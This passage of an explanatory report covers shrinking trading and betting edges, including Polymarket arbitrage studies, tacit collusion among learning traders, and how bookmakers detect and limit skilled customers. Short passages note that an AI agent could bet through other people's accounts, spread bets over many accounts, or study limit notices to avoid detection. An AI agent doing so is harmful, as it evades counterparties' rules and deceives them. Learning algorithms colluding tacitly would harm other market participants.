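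On Meng and Chen's curve, early adopters would shorten the half-life more than later ones. If λ stays constant, raising φ from zero to 0.35 cuts the half-life from 58 months to 27, and raising it again to 0.7 cuts it only to 18. This contradicts their statement that each new adopter shortens the half-life at an increasing rate.

Meng and Chen took the 18 months as an estimate for recent stock-picking strategies and worked backwards to δ, so it is not a prediction either, although the abstract says that the model "implies" it. The rest of their validation relies on simulations calibrated to real data. In these, for example, institutions' portfolios become 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024, and the typical AI fund's yearly return beyond what its risk would explain falls from 3.6% to 1.0%. The simulations show that the model can reproduce a decline, but they cannot show that AI caused a real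 one, and Meng and Chen acknowledge that a causal link remains to be established.

A further objection is that crowding gives traders a reason to be different, for example by training models to disagree with the market, as Hubáček and Šír do. Meng and Chen answer that the best data are available to everyone, that a fund manager risks less by failing with a standard method than with an unusual one, and that AI lets rivals imitate a new signal within days. The last point is the most persuasive because it applies even to a trader who finds an original signal. But it covers only signals that rivals can see or rediscover, so a firm with private data might keep its edge for much longer.

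### Arbitrage on Polymarket

In stocks, researchers have to infer an edge from average returns. On prediction markets, they can look for arbitrage directly, because contracts on the same event must have payouts that are consistent with each other, and Polymarket records every completed trade on a public blockchain.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from trading both "yes" and "no" on a single outcome, and about $29 million from trading across all the outcomes of one event, such as every candidate in an election. Arbitrage between separate but logically linked markets yielded only about $95,000. The ten most successful accounts together made $8.2 million, and the top one made $2 million in 4,049 transactions.

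Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used a stricter definition and found just $291,424 for the same twelve months, less than 1% of the earlier figure. Most of the difference comes from what each team counted:

- Saguillo and colleagues grouped each user's purchases over a window that they put at about an hour. Prices can move a lot in that time, so someone who bought "yes" and later bought "no" more cheaply may have taken a real risk in between. Gebele and colleagues required traders to complete a set within ten minutes, or to buy the contracts about ten seconds before converting them.
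- Saguillo and colleagues let traders leave out unlikely outcomes and estimated what those would have cost. Gebele and colleagues required the full set of contracts for whichever trade they were counting.
- Gebele and colleagues left out trades in "yes" and "no" on a single outcome. Polymarket treats an offer to buy "yes" at 40 cents as an offer to sell "no" at 60 cents, so if both sides were on sale for less than $1 in total, the orders would match each other at once.

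The $39.6 million therefore probably includes a good deal of profit that involved risk. The stricter figure will miss some genuine arbitrage that traders carried out more slowly or by other routes, but it is the better guide for an agent seeking near-certain profits.

*Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined the offers available to traders instead of completed trades, using 75 million snapshots of the orders on 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. It found seven moments during games when buying or selling both sides of one market appeared to guarantee a profit, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds. Even these may not have been real, because Gebele and colleagues checked a week of Polymarket's data feed, found only 20 such mismatches in 308 million messages, and attributed them to errors in the feed.

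Gaps between related markets were more common. A bet on a team to win, plus a bet on its opponent to win or lose by one point, must pay at least $1, because at least one of the two bets always wins. Cheng and colleagues found 290 occasions when the pair cost less than that, mostly near the end of a game. The median return was about 1%. A trader who put up to $100 into each would have made $559.59 in a month, and in 77% of cases there were too few contracts on offer to use the whole $100. Since the researchers could check each market only about every four or five seconds, they will have missed shorter gaps, which a faster agent might have caught.

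These totals cannot show a decline over time, because they cover different markets and count different things. A series within Gebele and colleagues' study gives better evidence. In an event with three possible winners, A, B and C, a "no" on A plus a "no" on B pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus a "yes" on C. Polymarket has a converter that lets traders swap the two "no" contracts for the cash and the "yes" at any time. If the two "no" contracts together cost $1.25 and a "yes" on C sells for 27 cents, the trader makes two cents immediately.

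Until July 2024 the median profit per conversion was about $1. It fell to about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and to about 8 cents by early 2026, while more conversions lost money. If the typical conversion stayed the same size, the edge halved about every five months. Gebele and colleagues read the fall as a sign of growing competition, but caution that the mix of markets and the amount of money in them also changed. Smaller conversions would also lower the dollar profit even if the edge stayed the same.

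The converter works in only one direction, so traders cannot use it to swap "yes" contracts for "no" contracts. If "yes" on all three outcomes costs 99 cents, they have to buy the set and wait until the event ends to collect $1. If that takes six months, the return is about 2% a year, and they might earn more elsewhere. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 profitable gaps on the side with a converter and 2,098 on the side without one. Anyone could see those 2,098 gaps, but few traders thought them worth the wait. The researchers also built a working prototype of the missing converter, and if Polymarket adopted something like it, many of these gaps would probably close.

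### Traders that learn to hold back

In all these cases, traders compete as hard as their costs allow. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) shows that learning algorithms may not compete this hard. In its simulated market, several informed traders, who know more about an asset's true value than the price shows, trade repeatedly. Each trader uses Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation and comes to favour the most profitable. The programs could not communicate, and the only past information they saw was the previous price. They still learned to trade less than competing traders would, which kept their profits above the competitive level.

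The two-trader version of the share example shows how this restraint can last. If each trader buys 2,500 shares instead of 3,333, the price rises only to $99.50 and each makes $1,250 instead of $1,111. Either trader could earn $1,406 for one round by buying 3,750 shares. But the other would see the higher price, infer that someone had bought more, and buy more as well, which would return both to $1,111. Compared with continuing to buy 2,500 shares, the trader who bought more first would gain $156 once and lose $139 in every later round.

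Economists call this tacit collusion because the traders restrain themselves without any agreement. It worked in Dou and colleagues' market only when there were few informed traders and random trading was not so heavy that it hid their orders. Prices also had to be fairly inefficient to begin with, since otherwise there was little profit to protect.

Dou and colleagues found that traders can also hold back because they have learned badly. A program that tries a large order, loses money through bad luck and seldom tries again may never learn that large orders are profitable. If all the traders use similar programs, they trade too little, and the edge stays large for everyone. This can happen even where prices are efficient or random trading is heavy. It lasts only until someone brings a better algorithm, because that trader could place larger orders and take more of the profit.

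Any arrangement that keeps profits high faces the same threat. If two traders make $1,250 each, a third has a good reason to pay for the research and join them. Dou and colleagues fixed the number of traders and deliberately chose simple algorithms, so their simulations show that restraint can arise but don't establish that it is common. The shrinking profits on Polymarket's conversions look more like the result of competition than of restraint.

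Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, got a different result with more capable learners. Their traders used neural networks to learn from experience how much to invest in each of ten American shares, in a market calibrated to real data. The traders could not see anything that depended on past trades, so they could not retaliate in the way that supports tacit collusion. The researchers compared them with ideal traders who understood the market perfectly.

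When there were only a few AI traders, they behaved much like the ideal ones, but they did worse as their number or wealth grew. A learning trader has to experiment, and its experiments move prices. Other learning traders cannot distinguish these movements from real signals or from the effects of their own orders. The AI traders then invested too aggressively as competition increased. Their profits fell below those of the ideal traders, yet share prices stayed more predictable than they would have been with ideal traders.

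So leftover mispricing doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is earning more from it. It came with higher profits in Dou and colleagues' market, because the traders held back, but with lower profits in Gufler and colleagues' market, because the traders interfered with one another's learning. Replaying historical prices would not show either effect.

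## How a counterparty recognises a profitable customer

A bookmaker or dealer has to identify a skilled customer before restricting them or charging them more, whereas rivals can compete an edge away without knowing who else is trading on it. A bookmaker that looks only at profit needs as long as the bettor does to tell skill from luck. The way prices move after each bet or trade can reveal skill much sooner.

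### Why profit is slow

Suppose a customer bets $1 at a time at even money and has an edge of 3%. Each bet wins or loses a dollar, so the standard deviation of a single result is about $1, while the average profit is only three cents. The expected profit reaches two standard errors above zero after

number of bets = (2 × standard deviation / average)²

which here is (2 × 1 / 0.03)², or about 4,400 bets. At three bets a day, that takes four years. Even then, the bookmaker has only an even chance of catching this customer, because about half of all customers with the same edge will have won less than expected. A four-in-five chance takes about 9,000 bets.

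Longer odds lengthen the wait. At decimal odds of 10, the standard deviation is about $3, and the same 3% edge takes about 41,000 bets to show. Medical Xpress (2014) describes a simulation in which researchers placed equal bets on randomly chosen horses in 211 weekend races. The results varied so widely, even after many bets, that a bettor would need an extremely high number of wins to show any skill.

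### Closing line value

Closing line value is how much better the odds a bettor took were than the final odds before the event:

closing line value = odds taken / closing odds − 1

A bettor who takes odds of 2.10 that close at 2.00 has a closing line value of 5%. Closing line value varies much less than profit, because odds usually move by a few percent while a bet wins or loses the whole stake. If a customer's closing line value averages 3% with a standard deviation of 5%, the same formula gives (2 × 5 / 3)², or about 12 bets. The customer who bets three times a day would stand out after four days instead of four years.

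The number of bets needed depends on the standard deviation, which the betting analyst Joseph Buchdahl puts at about 10%. That would raise the number from 12 to 45. In *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*, he estimates that a skilled bettor might need as few as 50 bets to show an edge this way, compared with several thousand using profit. The bets also have to be fairly independent, because twelve bets prompted by the same injury report are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

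Bookmakers seem to use this measure. Rex Beyers, a longtime bookmaker, told InGame that in the short term beating the number matters more than winning the bet. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently beat the closing odds were more likely to have their betting limits reduced.

All this assumes that the closing odds are accurate. If the closing odds, once the bookmaker's margin is removed, equal 1/*p*, where *p* is the true probability, then closing line value equals the edge. The usual argument for this assumption is that closing odds reflect all the news and money that arrived before the start. In *Lessons hidden in sports betting markets*, Lopez considers them the most accurate public information about a professional game.

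Two betting records support this indirectly. Both used the odds at Pinnacle, a bookmaker that accepts skilled bettors, to find odds that were too generous at other bookmakers. Buchdahl's method had an expected return of 4.0% and an actual return of 3.4% over nearly 20,000 bets. *A view from the Pinnacle* used football odds that Buchdahl had collected and found an expected return of 3.8% and an actual return of 3.6% over 31,247 bets. These bets relied on Pinnacle's odds from before the close, which should be slightly less accurate than its closing odds.

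Closing line value can be misleading if the bookmaker's margin is not removed from the closing odds. Whelan's *The Truth about Closing Line Value* examined odds on 3,670 American professional basketball games without removing the margin. One group of bets beat the closing odds by an average of 5% but made a profit of only 0.2%. This is close to what accurate closing odds would produce, because the margin was about 4.5% and 1.05 × 0.955 is just over 1, but Whelan presents it as a reason to distrust closing line value. By the same arithmetic, a customer who beats the unadjusted closing odds by 3% can expect to lose 1.6% of the money they stake. A bookmaker that forgot the margin could wrongly identify this customer as a winner after 12 bets.

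The test also misses some real winners. Buchdahl points out that a bettor with a new forecasting model may know things that the closing odds do not yet reflect. An AI agent with such a model could profit for some time without beating the closing odds. The test can also wrongly identify a customer as a winner. If a bookmaker cuts its odds because a customer has bet, that customer gains closing line value whether or not the bet was a good one. The bookmaker can avoid this error by using another firm's closing odds for the comparison.

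### Markouts

A currency has no closing odds, so a dealer, a firm that trades with customers on its own account, compares each trade with the market price a fixed time later. The markout is how far the price has moved in the trader's favour by then:

markout = side × (market price *t* seconds later − trade price)

Here side is +1 if the customer bought and −1 if the customer sold. The market price is usually the midpoint between the best prices for buying and selling. Suppose a dealer sells euros at $20 per million above the midpoint and buys them at $20 per million below it. One customer makes five trades:

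| Customer's trade | Trade price | Midpoint 10 seconds later | Markout per million euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | $1.10002 | $1.10009 | +$70 |
| Sells | $1.10007 | $1.10001 | +$60 |
| Buys | $1.10003 | $1.10000 | −$30 |
| Sells | $1.09998 | $1.09990 | +$80 |
| Buys | $1.09992 | $1.09994 | +$20 |

The average markout is +$40, whereas a customer with no information would average −$20, which is the dealer's charge. Five trades are weak evidence, but active customers trade so often that the evidence builds up quickly.

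The choice of *t* affects which customers look dangerous. *Detecting Toxic Flow* (Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2023) plots the profit that two customers of a currency broker would have made by closing their trades after each delay of up to ten seconds. More than half of one customer's trades were profitable within half a second, while the other's typical trade stayed at a loss for the full ten seconds. A profit that appears within half a second suggests latency arbitrage, in which a trader profits from a stale price before whoever quoted it can update it. A profit that builds over several minutes is more likely to come from better information, but the price also moves for many unrelated reasons in that time.

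### Predicting toxic trades

Dealers call a stream of customer orders toxic if they tend to lose money filling them. Much of the danger is adverse selection, the loss from trading with people who accept a price only when it is wrong in their favour. Cartea and colleagues apply the label to single trades, counting a trade as toxic if the customer could have closed it at a profit at some point within a chosen window. For example, a purchase is toxic if, before the window ends, someone offers to pay more than the customer paid.

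Under this definition an ignorant customer can make a toxic trade by luck. Even if the price moves at random, it will probably cover the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, at some point if the window is long enough. For a random walk, Cartea and colleagues give the probability as

2 × (1 − Φ(*s* / (σ√*G*)))

where *s* is the spread, σ is the volatility per square root of a second, *G* is the window in seconds and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this with their data, which cover 462,023 trades between euros and dollars by six customers of LMAX Broker from June to October 2022. The last column scales the formula to match the data at ten seconds.

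| Window | Toxic trades in the data | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 seconds | 25.5% | 22% |
| 10 seconds | 38.2% | 38% |
| 30 seconds | 58.4% | 61% |
| 70 seconds | 71.0% | 74% |

Over the longer windows, the share of toxic trades is about what chance would produce. The excess at one second could come from customers who react faster than the dealer, but sudden price jumps and unusually narrow spreads would have the same effect. The ranking of customers also depends on the window. The customer with the highest share of toxic trades at one second (8.3%) had the lowest share at 70 seconds (63.9%).

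Cartea and colleagues then tried to predict which trades would turn out toxic. They trained a neural network on about a month of trades, using 183 inputs that described the market and the customer, including the customer's recent trades and past share of toxic ones. From August to October, their method, PULSE, updated the network each time a trade's outcome became known. It adjusted only 120 numbers instead of all 38,700 in the network, so updating and predicting together took less than a millisecond.

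They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random toxic trade as riskier than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 50%. For a 30-second window, PULSE scored highest at 62.5%, which means it still rated the harmless trade as riskier in three out of eight pairs. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 56.8%, and logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, scored 50.0%.

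Cartea and colleagues tested a running average of the share of past trades that were toxic, to represent the common practice of labelling whole customers as toxic. It predicted which trades would be toxic about as well as chance. The comparison is a little unfair, because a single average for everyone gives nearly the same score to every trade, and separate averages for each customer did better. Customer-specific inputs also helped the neural network. Removing them cut its predictive ability for the busiest customer by close to 20%.

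A broker can use such a prediction to decide whether to keep a trade on its own books or pass it on to the market. In a simplified version of Cartea and colleagues' model, the broker earns half the spread on a trade it keeps and loses a larger amount if the trade is toxic. If those amounts are $20 and $70 per million euros, the broker should keep trades with a predicted risk below 20/70, or 29%. In a replay of the data, the broker earned more on the trades it kept with PULSE than with the other methods, in every window tested. But the researchers picked the most profitable cutoff for each method after seeing the results, and assumed that passing trades on would not move the market, so a real broker would probably gain less.

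### Signs in a customer's behaviour

Bookmakers also look at how a customer bets. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 9.11.24 OPEN* (2024) record a BetMGM lawyer saying at a September 2024 hearing that the company based its decisions on betting patterns and not exclusively on results. The companies were defending their practices to a regulator and gave no figures on how well any particular sign identifies a profitable customer.

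One sign is timing. In courtsiding, someone at a match bets on what they have just seen before the bookmaker's data feed reports it. Caesars told the hearing that it also monitors computer programs, which are often attached to legitimate players' accounts to place rapid bets.

A customer's choice of markets can be another sign. Vixio's *Operators Explain Wagering Limits To Massachusetts Regulators* (2024) reports that FanDuel takes bets on about 37,000 markets a day, and that its representative conceded that some customers have more information or a better model. A bookmaker cannot price that many markets equally well, so a customer who keeps choosing obscure ones may be looking for its mistakes. In CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors*, the head of Prime Sports, a smaller bookmaker, gives the Patriot League, a minor college basketball competition,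 as an example of a market where experts often know more than the bookmaker.

Bookmakers also notice breaks in a customer's routine, such as a $5,000 bet from someone who usually stakes $25. *Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited* (Dorson, 2025) describes a case in which a DraftKings employee's mistake inflated the odds on bets involving one baseball player. A customer staked $12,950 on 27 similar combinations and was due $934,148. DraftKings argued that the repeated bets and unusually large deposits showed that the customer knew about the error. The regulator's staff thought the repetition might suggest the customer knew but found no direct evidence, and the commission made DraftKings pay.

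Linked accounts are harder to spot because each bet can look ordinary when the bookmaker checks one account at a time. BetMGM looks for groups of accounts that bet on the same outcome at the same moment, as members of a betting syndicate do.

An AI agent would probably show some of these signs more strongly than a person. It can react within seconds at any hour, search thousands of obscure markets and size every bet by the same rule. *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial* (Koltsova, 2026) argues that brokers should now treat "too consistent" behaviour as a warning. Koltsova works in marketing for financial technology companies and offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible for agents that repeat one strategy without variation.

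The same agent might lack other signs. It cannot watch from a stadium, although it could buy a faster data feed. It also has no reason to raise its stake from $25 to $5,000 unless its staking rule calls for it. Regular behaviour suggests that a program is placing the bets, but it is weak evidence of whether they are good. The frontier models that Grady and colleagues tested on football betting lost money on average, so a bookmaker that turned away every customer that looked like an AI agent would have lost some profitable business.

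### False alarms

When winners are rare, even a fairly accurate test mostly catches other people. Suppose a bookmaker has 100,000 customers, of whom 1% have an edge. Its test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

| | Customers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an edge | 1,000 | 900 |
| Without an edge | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 |

Only 15% of the flagged customers have an edge. The test would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of ordinary customers for half of those flagged to have one. Applying a second test of the same accuracy to the flagged customers would raise the share to 77% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but often they won't be. For example, someone who bets on obscure markets because they love a minor league may also sometimes beat the closing odds, because odds in those markets move a lot.

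A bookmaker may accept many false alarms because missing a winner costs more than turning away an ordinary customer. Suppose an ordinary customer stakes $1,000 a year and loses 4.5% of it, while a skilled one stakes $100,000 with a 3% edge. The bookmaker earns $45 from the first and loses $3,000 to the second, so it could turn away 66 ordinary customers for each skilled one it stops and still come out ahead, but in the table it turns away fewer than six.

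Operators admit some mistakes. At the Massachusetts hearing, BetMGM said a review could classify a self-described casual bettor as an "advantage player", the industry's term for someone with an edge, and Fanatics acknowledged errors in restricting accounts. A Fanatics executive also said that half of the customers it limited were losing overall at the time, and that it left 90% of its winners unrestricted, according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Operators Discuss When They Limit Bettors*.

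The Fanatics figures do not show how many of the limited customers had an edge. A customer with a 3% edge at even money has about a one-in-three chance of being behind after 100 bets, so a bookmaker that acts early will limit many skilled customers who are losing. It would also have good reason to leave most winners alone, because many customers without an edge win by luck. If customers bet on a 50% chance at odds of 1.91, where the expected loss is 4.5%, about 31% of them would still be ahead after 100 bets. The figures therefore support the claim that bookmakers look beyond profit, but they are consistent with either a very good or a poor test for which customers have an edge.

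### When one bettor uses several accounts

A test that examines each account separately has less evidence per account if one bettor uses several. The average result stays the same, but each account has fewer bets, so its average is less certain. If a customer places 48 bets in one account, with an average closing line value of 3% and a standard deviation of 5%, the average is 4.2 standard errors above zero. If the same bets are split equally among four accounts, the average in each is only 2.1 standard errors above zero, and with twelve accounts it is 1.2. In general, splitting the bets equally among *m* accounts divides the number of standard errors by √*m*.

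Sybil accounts are many accounts run by one actor that appear to belong to different people. Identity checks make them harder to create at a licensed bookmaker than on Polymarket, where traders have mass-produced accounts. If a firm can tell that several accounts belong together, it can pool their bets and recover the evidence lost when the bets were split up.

Searching for those links also produces false alarms. A set of 100,000 accounts contains about 5 billion pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance per pair would occur about 5,000 times. Customers who use the same AI model could produce many more matches without having met. Even agents built on different companies' models can behave alike, as the World Cup forecasts showed.

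## Limits, bans and account closures

Once a casino or bookmaker decides that a customer has an edge, it can refuse the customer's bets or cap them at a few dollars without changing its rules or odds for anyone else. Casinos were excluding skilled blackjack players decades before online bookmakers existed, partly because changing the game had proved expensive.

### Card counters

Thorp's 1962 book on card counting, *Beat the Dealer*, showed that blackjack sometimes favours the player. An ace with a ten-value card, called a blackjack, usually pays the player 3 to 2, whereas the dealer's blackjack wins only the player's stake. The chance of getting one is 4.8% from a full deck, but 9.2% from a half deck that still holds three aces and ten of the sixteen ten-value cards. The dealer's chance rises equally, but the player gains more because of the higher payout. A counter tallies the cards dealt,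 bets little most of the time and bets heavily when the remaining cards favour the player.

In April 1964, Las Vegas casinos responded to card counters by changing the rules of blackjack. Players could no longer split a pair of aces into two hands, and could double their stake only on a total of 11. The changes hurt ordinary players as well as counters. Many stopped playing, and the casinos restored the old rules within weeks.

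Casinos later dealt from several decks at once, which makes each dealt card less informative. After four aces are dealt, a single deck has none left, but a six-deck game still has 20. Dealers also shuffled earlier, so counters had less time to use what they knew. But a table earns nothing while the dealer shuffles. A casino that excludes a counter loses only that counter's business, and Nevada allows this.

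In 1979, Resorts International, a casino in Atlantic City, New Jersey, excluded the professional card counter Ken Uston, who sued. In *Uston v. Resorts* (1982), the state's Supreme Court ruled that only the Casino Control Commission could exclude people for how they played a licensed game, and that the commission had made no rule against counters. The court also held that a business open to the public may not turn people away unreasonably.

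Atlantic City's casinos then relied more on extra decks and early shuffling. State rules eventually let them also lower the maximum bet for a suspected card counter, who could stay at the table but earn little. Online bookmakers use a similar method.

### Beating bookmakers with their own odds

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, describe a football betting strategy that worked until bookmakers cut their stakes. They made no attempt to forecast matches better than the bookmakers did. Instead, they averaged the odds that up to 32 bookmakers offered on each result and looked for one whose odds were far above the average. Their program recommended a bet when

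best odds > 1 / (1/average odds − 0.05)

If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, the right-hand side is 1/0.45, so the best odds have to be above 2.22. The 0.05 covers the bookmakers' margin and leaves some room for profit. In ten years of matches, home teams won about 3.4 percentage points less often than the average odds implied. A home win at average odds of 2.00 therefore had a true chance of about 47%, and a bet at 2.25 had an edge of about 5%.

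They tested the strategy on 479,440 past matches, then on six months of odds they recorded as the odds changed. After practicing without money, they placed real bets. The table assumes a $50 stake on every bet.

| Test | Bets | Profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | $98,865 | 3.5% |
| Odds 1–5 hours before kickoff, 2015–16 | 6,994 | $34,932 | 10.0% |
| Practice without money, 2016 | 407 | $1,128.50 | 5.5% |
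| Real money, 2016 | 265 | $957.50 | 7.2% |

Kaunitz and colleagues give the real-money return as 8.5%, which would be right only if the average stake had been about $42.50.

The long simulation is good evidence that some odds were too generous. Random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3% in the same data, and they had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching the strategy's profit. But the simulation probably overstates what a bettor could have earned. The researchers chose the 0.05 after comparing the simulated profits from several values. When they checked bookmakers' websites, about 30% of the odds on their screen had already changed. The strategy still made a profit when they repeated the simulation with a random 30% of matches removed. However, bookmakers probably correct their worst errors first, so the bets lost to changed odds may have been the best ones.

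The real-money profit is weak evidence by itself because it was only about one standard error above zero. Even with the practice bets included, random betting would have done at least as well about one time in eleven.

Bookmakers still restricted the researchers' betting within months. They held some bets for manual inspection, refused others, or offered to take less than $50. William Hill would accept about $24 on one bet, Interwetten $11.11, Betway $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25. At a return of 7.2%, a $1.25 bet would earn nine cents, and the researchers stopped betting.

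The bookmakers probably reacted to the pattern of the bets, since a customer who only takes odds well above other bookmakers' is easy to recognise. They could hardly have concluded from 265 bets, spread over several firms, that these customers would keep winning.

### Why bookmakers leave the odds alone

Suppose ten skilled customers each stake £20,000 a month with a 4% edge, costing the bookmaker £8,000 a month. If it cuts their stakes to a tenth, they cost it £800 a month, and the odds stay the same for every other customer.

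The bookmaker could save the same money by correcting its odds only if it found its errors before skilled customers did, which is difficult for a firm with as many markets as FanDuel. Limiting a customer works in all of those markets at once, including those where the bookmaker has yet to make a mistake. Some generous odds are also deliberate. Kaunitz and colleagues note that bookmakers may raise odds to attract customers, or to draw bets onto one team when too many customers have backed the other. Lowering those odds for everyone would defeat either purpose.

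Skilled customers can be useful, however, because their bets reveal which odds are wrong. The head of Prime Sports told the Massachusetts regulator that "those players are working for us, in a way", CBS Sports reported. Suppose a skilled customer stakes £200 with a 4% edge, which costs the bookmaker £8 on average. If the bookmaker responds by correcting the odds before other customers stake £5,000 on the same result, it saves £200. A bookmaker that gets its odds from another firm, or is slow to change them, gains much less from skilled customers' bets.

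A low limit might let a bookmaker keep learning from a skilled customer's bets while losing less money on them. The bookmaker learns nearly as much about the odds from a £20 bet as from a £200 bet, at a tenth of the cost. This could be one reason to limit a winner instead of closing the account, though a customer with a very low limit may stop betting.

When a bookmaker limits a customer who found a pricing mistake, the mistake can remain for the next customer, whereas competition would correct it. An AI agent that tests a strategy on recorded odds may therefore find an edge that has lasted for years because bookmakers stop people from using it at scale.

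Such an agent needs to estimate how long it will be able to bet. If it stakes $100 at a time with a 5% edge, and a bookmaker limits it after 50 bets, it earns about $250 there. If it can repeat this at only 32 bookmakers, it would earn about $8,000 in total, less the cost of running the agent.

An AI agent whose account was limited or closed would have an obvious reason to bet through other people's accounts. Bookmakers have rules to counter this. Fanatics, for example, reserves the right to limit customers who act as a group to a single maximum payout, according to house rules in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Packet 5.21.24 OPEN* (2024).

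### How common limits are

Bookmakers rarely publish figures on limits, but the Massachusetts Gaming Commission obtained some from the firms it licenses. It asked for each limited customer's stake factor, the share of the normal maximum bet that the bookmaker allows that customer. In December 2024, the firms had limited an average of 0.64% of accounts, most of them severely:

| Stake factor | Share of limited accounts | Number per 100,000 accounts |
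|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 12.7% | 81 |
| 1–24% | 57.6% | 369 |
| 25–49% | 11.9% | 76 |
| 50–74% | 14.3% | 92 |
| 75–99% | 3.4% | 22 |

If the normal maximum bet is $1,000, seven in ten limited accounts would be capped below $250, and about one in eight would be capped below $10.

The 0.64% figure understates how often bookmakers limit people who bet well. The commission asked for data on all registered customers, which would include people who signed up, bet once and never returned. It also counted accounts rather than people, and one skilled bettor may have a limited account at every firm. If 1% of accounts belonged to customers with an edge, as in the earlier example of false alarms, bookmakers could have limited nearly two-thirds of those accounts and still reported 0.64%.

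The commission's staff measured customers' skill by closing line value and found that bookmakers tended to lower limits for customers who beat the closing odds and raise them for those who did not. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs, who may have a personal host at the bookmaker. The staff did not publish how strongly limits were linked to closing line value, and they acknowledged that other factors probably influence limits too.

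In June 2025, most of these accounts had the same stake factor as six months earlier, even where the customer's closing line value had changed substantially. Bookmakers had already raised or lowered the limits on all of them by December, so the comparison shows how rarely bookmakers revised those decisions, but not how quickly they limit new winners.

Some caution about revising limits is reasonable, because a customer allowed to bet only $5 might place few bets, and a few bets are weak evidence. But the result means that a customer limited by mistake could wait a long time for the bookmaker to notice. The bookmaker has little reason to check, because it loses only a small amount by turning away an ordinary customer. InGame reported that commissioners were most concerned about these customers at the September 2025 meeting where staff presented the figures, and that one asked how people get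 out of the "box".

### Telling customers why

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Minimum and Maximum Wagers; Additional Wagering Requirements* lets bookmakers limit a customer's bets for reasons they consider "necessary or appropriate". The commission's staff listed several ways to restrict this discretion, including reviewing every limited account every six months and capping the share of customers a bookmaker may limit. The commissioners chose to require bookmakers to explain the limits they impose.

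*If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) describes the rule, which the commission adopted in February 2026 and which took effect on June 1. A bookmaker must tell a customer about a limit within 48 hours and give a specific reason. It must send a new notice each time it lowers the limit, for example from $75 to $50 and then to $25, and must also explain limits it imposed before the rule existed. Operators had argued that they limited few customers, and one commissioner replied that reviewing them all should then be manageable. The rule does not restrict how low bookmakers can set limits.

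One operator had proposed explaining limits as "due to a business decision", which Commissioner Paul Brodeur called "kind of offensive". The notices bookmakers eventually sent were only somewhat better. DraftKings told one customer that it had seen activity "indicative of indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". Edelstein points out in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They're Limited* that another customer's letter, about exploiting delays in live odds, contained the same repeated words, so both probably came from a template. Most of the Fanatics notices in Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* cited a link to "a network of restricted users" whose bets suggested arbitrage.

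These reasons are consistent with the signs of skill that bookmakers look for in customers. The reasons describe a type of behaviour but don't identify the bets that led to the decision, so a customer who hadn't behaved that way would struggle to dispute them. More detail would help such customers, but it would also help skilled ones avoid detection. An AI agent, for example, could compare the notices from many accounts and learn which bets to avoid.

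Some bookmakers may have found a way around the rule. Several bettors reported that operators closed their accounts instead of sending a notice, according to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*. A spokesperson for the commission replied that the rule concerned limits and did not address closures, and the commission said it would follow up if closures became a widespread substitute. Nobody has published a count of these closures. Bookmakers also have other ways to turn customers away, because state rules let them reserve the right to refuse a bet or deposit at any time, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 248.12 Redline*.

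Blockport reports that DraftKings' chief executive, Jason Robins, has said publicly that the company does not want to keep customers who are trying to win. On this view, a bookmaker sells entertainment and may decline to sell it to professionals. Bettors reply that the bookmaker chose the price. Sigma Squirrel, the pseudonym of a board member of the campaign group American Bettors' Voice, compared a bet to any other product: "I'm buying the product they offered to me." Kaunitz and colleagues make a similar complaint, likening turning away winning bettors to bait advertising, in which a shop advertises goods it does not intend to sell.

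The comparison with a shop only partly supports the bettors. Shops often limit how many discounted items each customer may buy, and most people accept this if the sign states the limit. Fewer would accept a shop that based the limit on how good each customer was at spotting bargains and told them only at the till. This supports disclosing limits in advertisements, as the commission's staff also suggested, more than it supports forcing bookmakers to accept large bets from everyone. Bookmakers forced to do so would probably offer worse odds or fewer obscure markets, which would also hurt ordinary customers, as the changes to blackjack rules in Las Vegas did.

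### Shopping sites that bar AI agents

Some online shops now turn away AI agents whether or not the agents get a good deal. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, broke the site's terms and created security risks. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product for the user.

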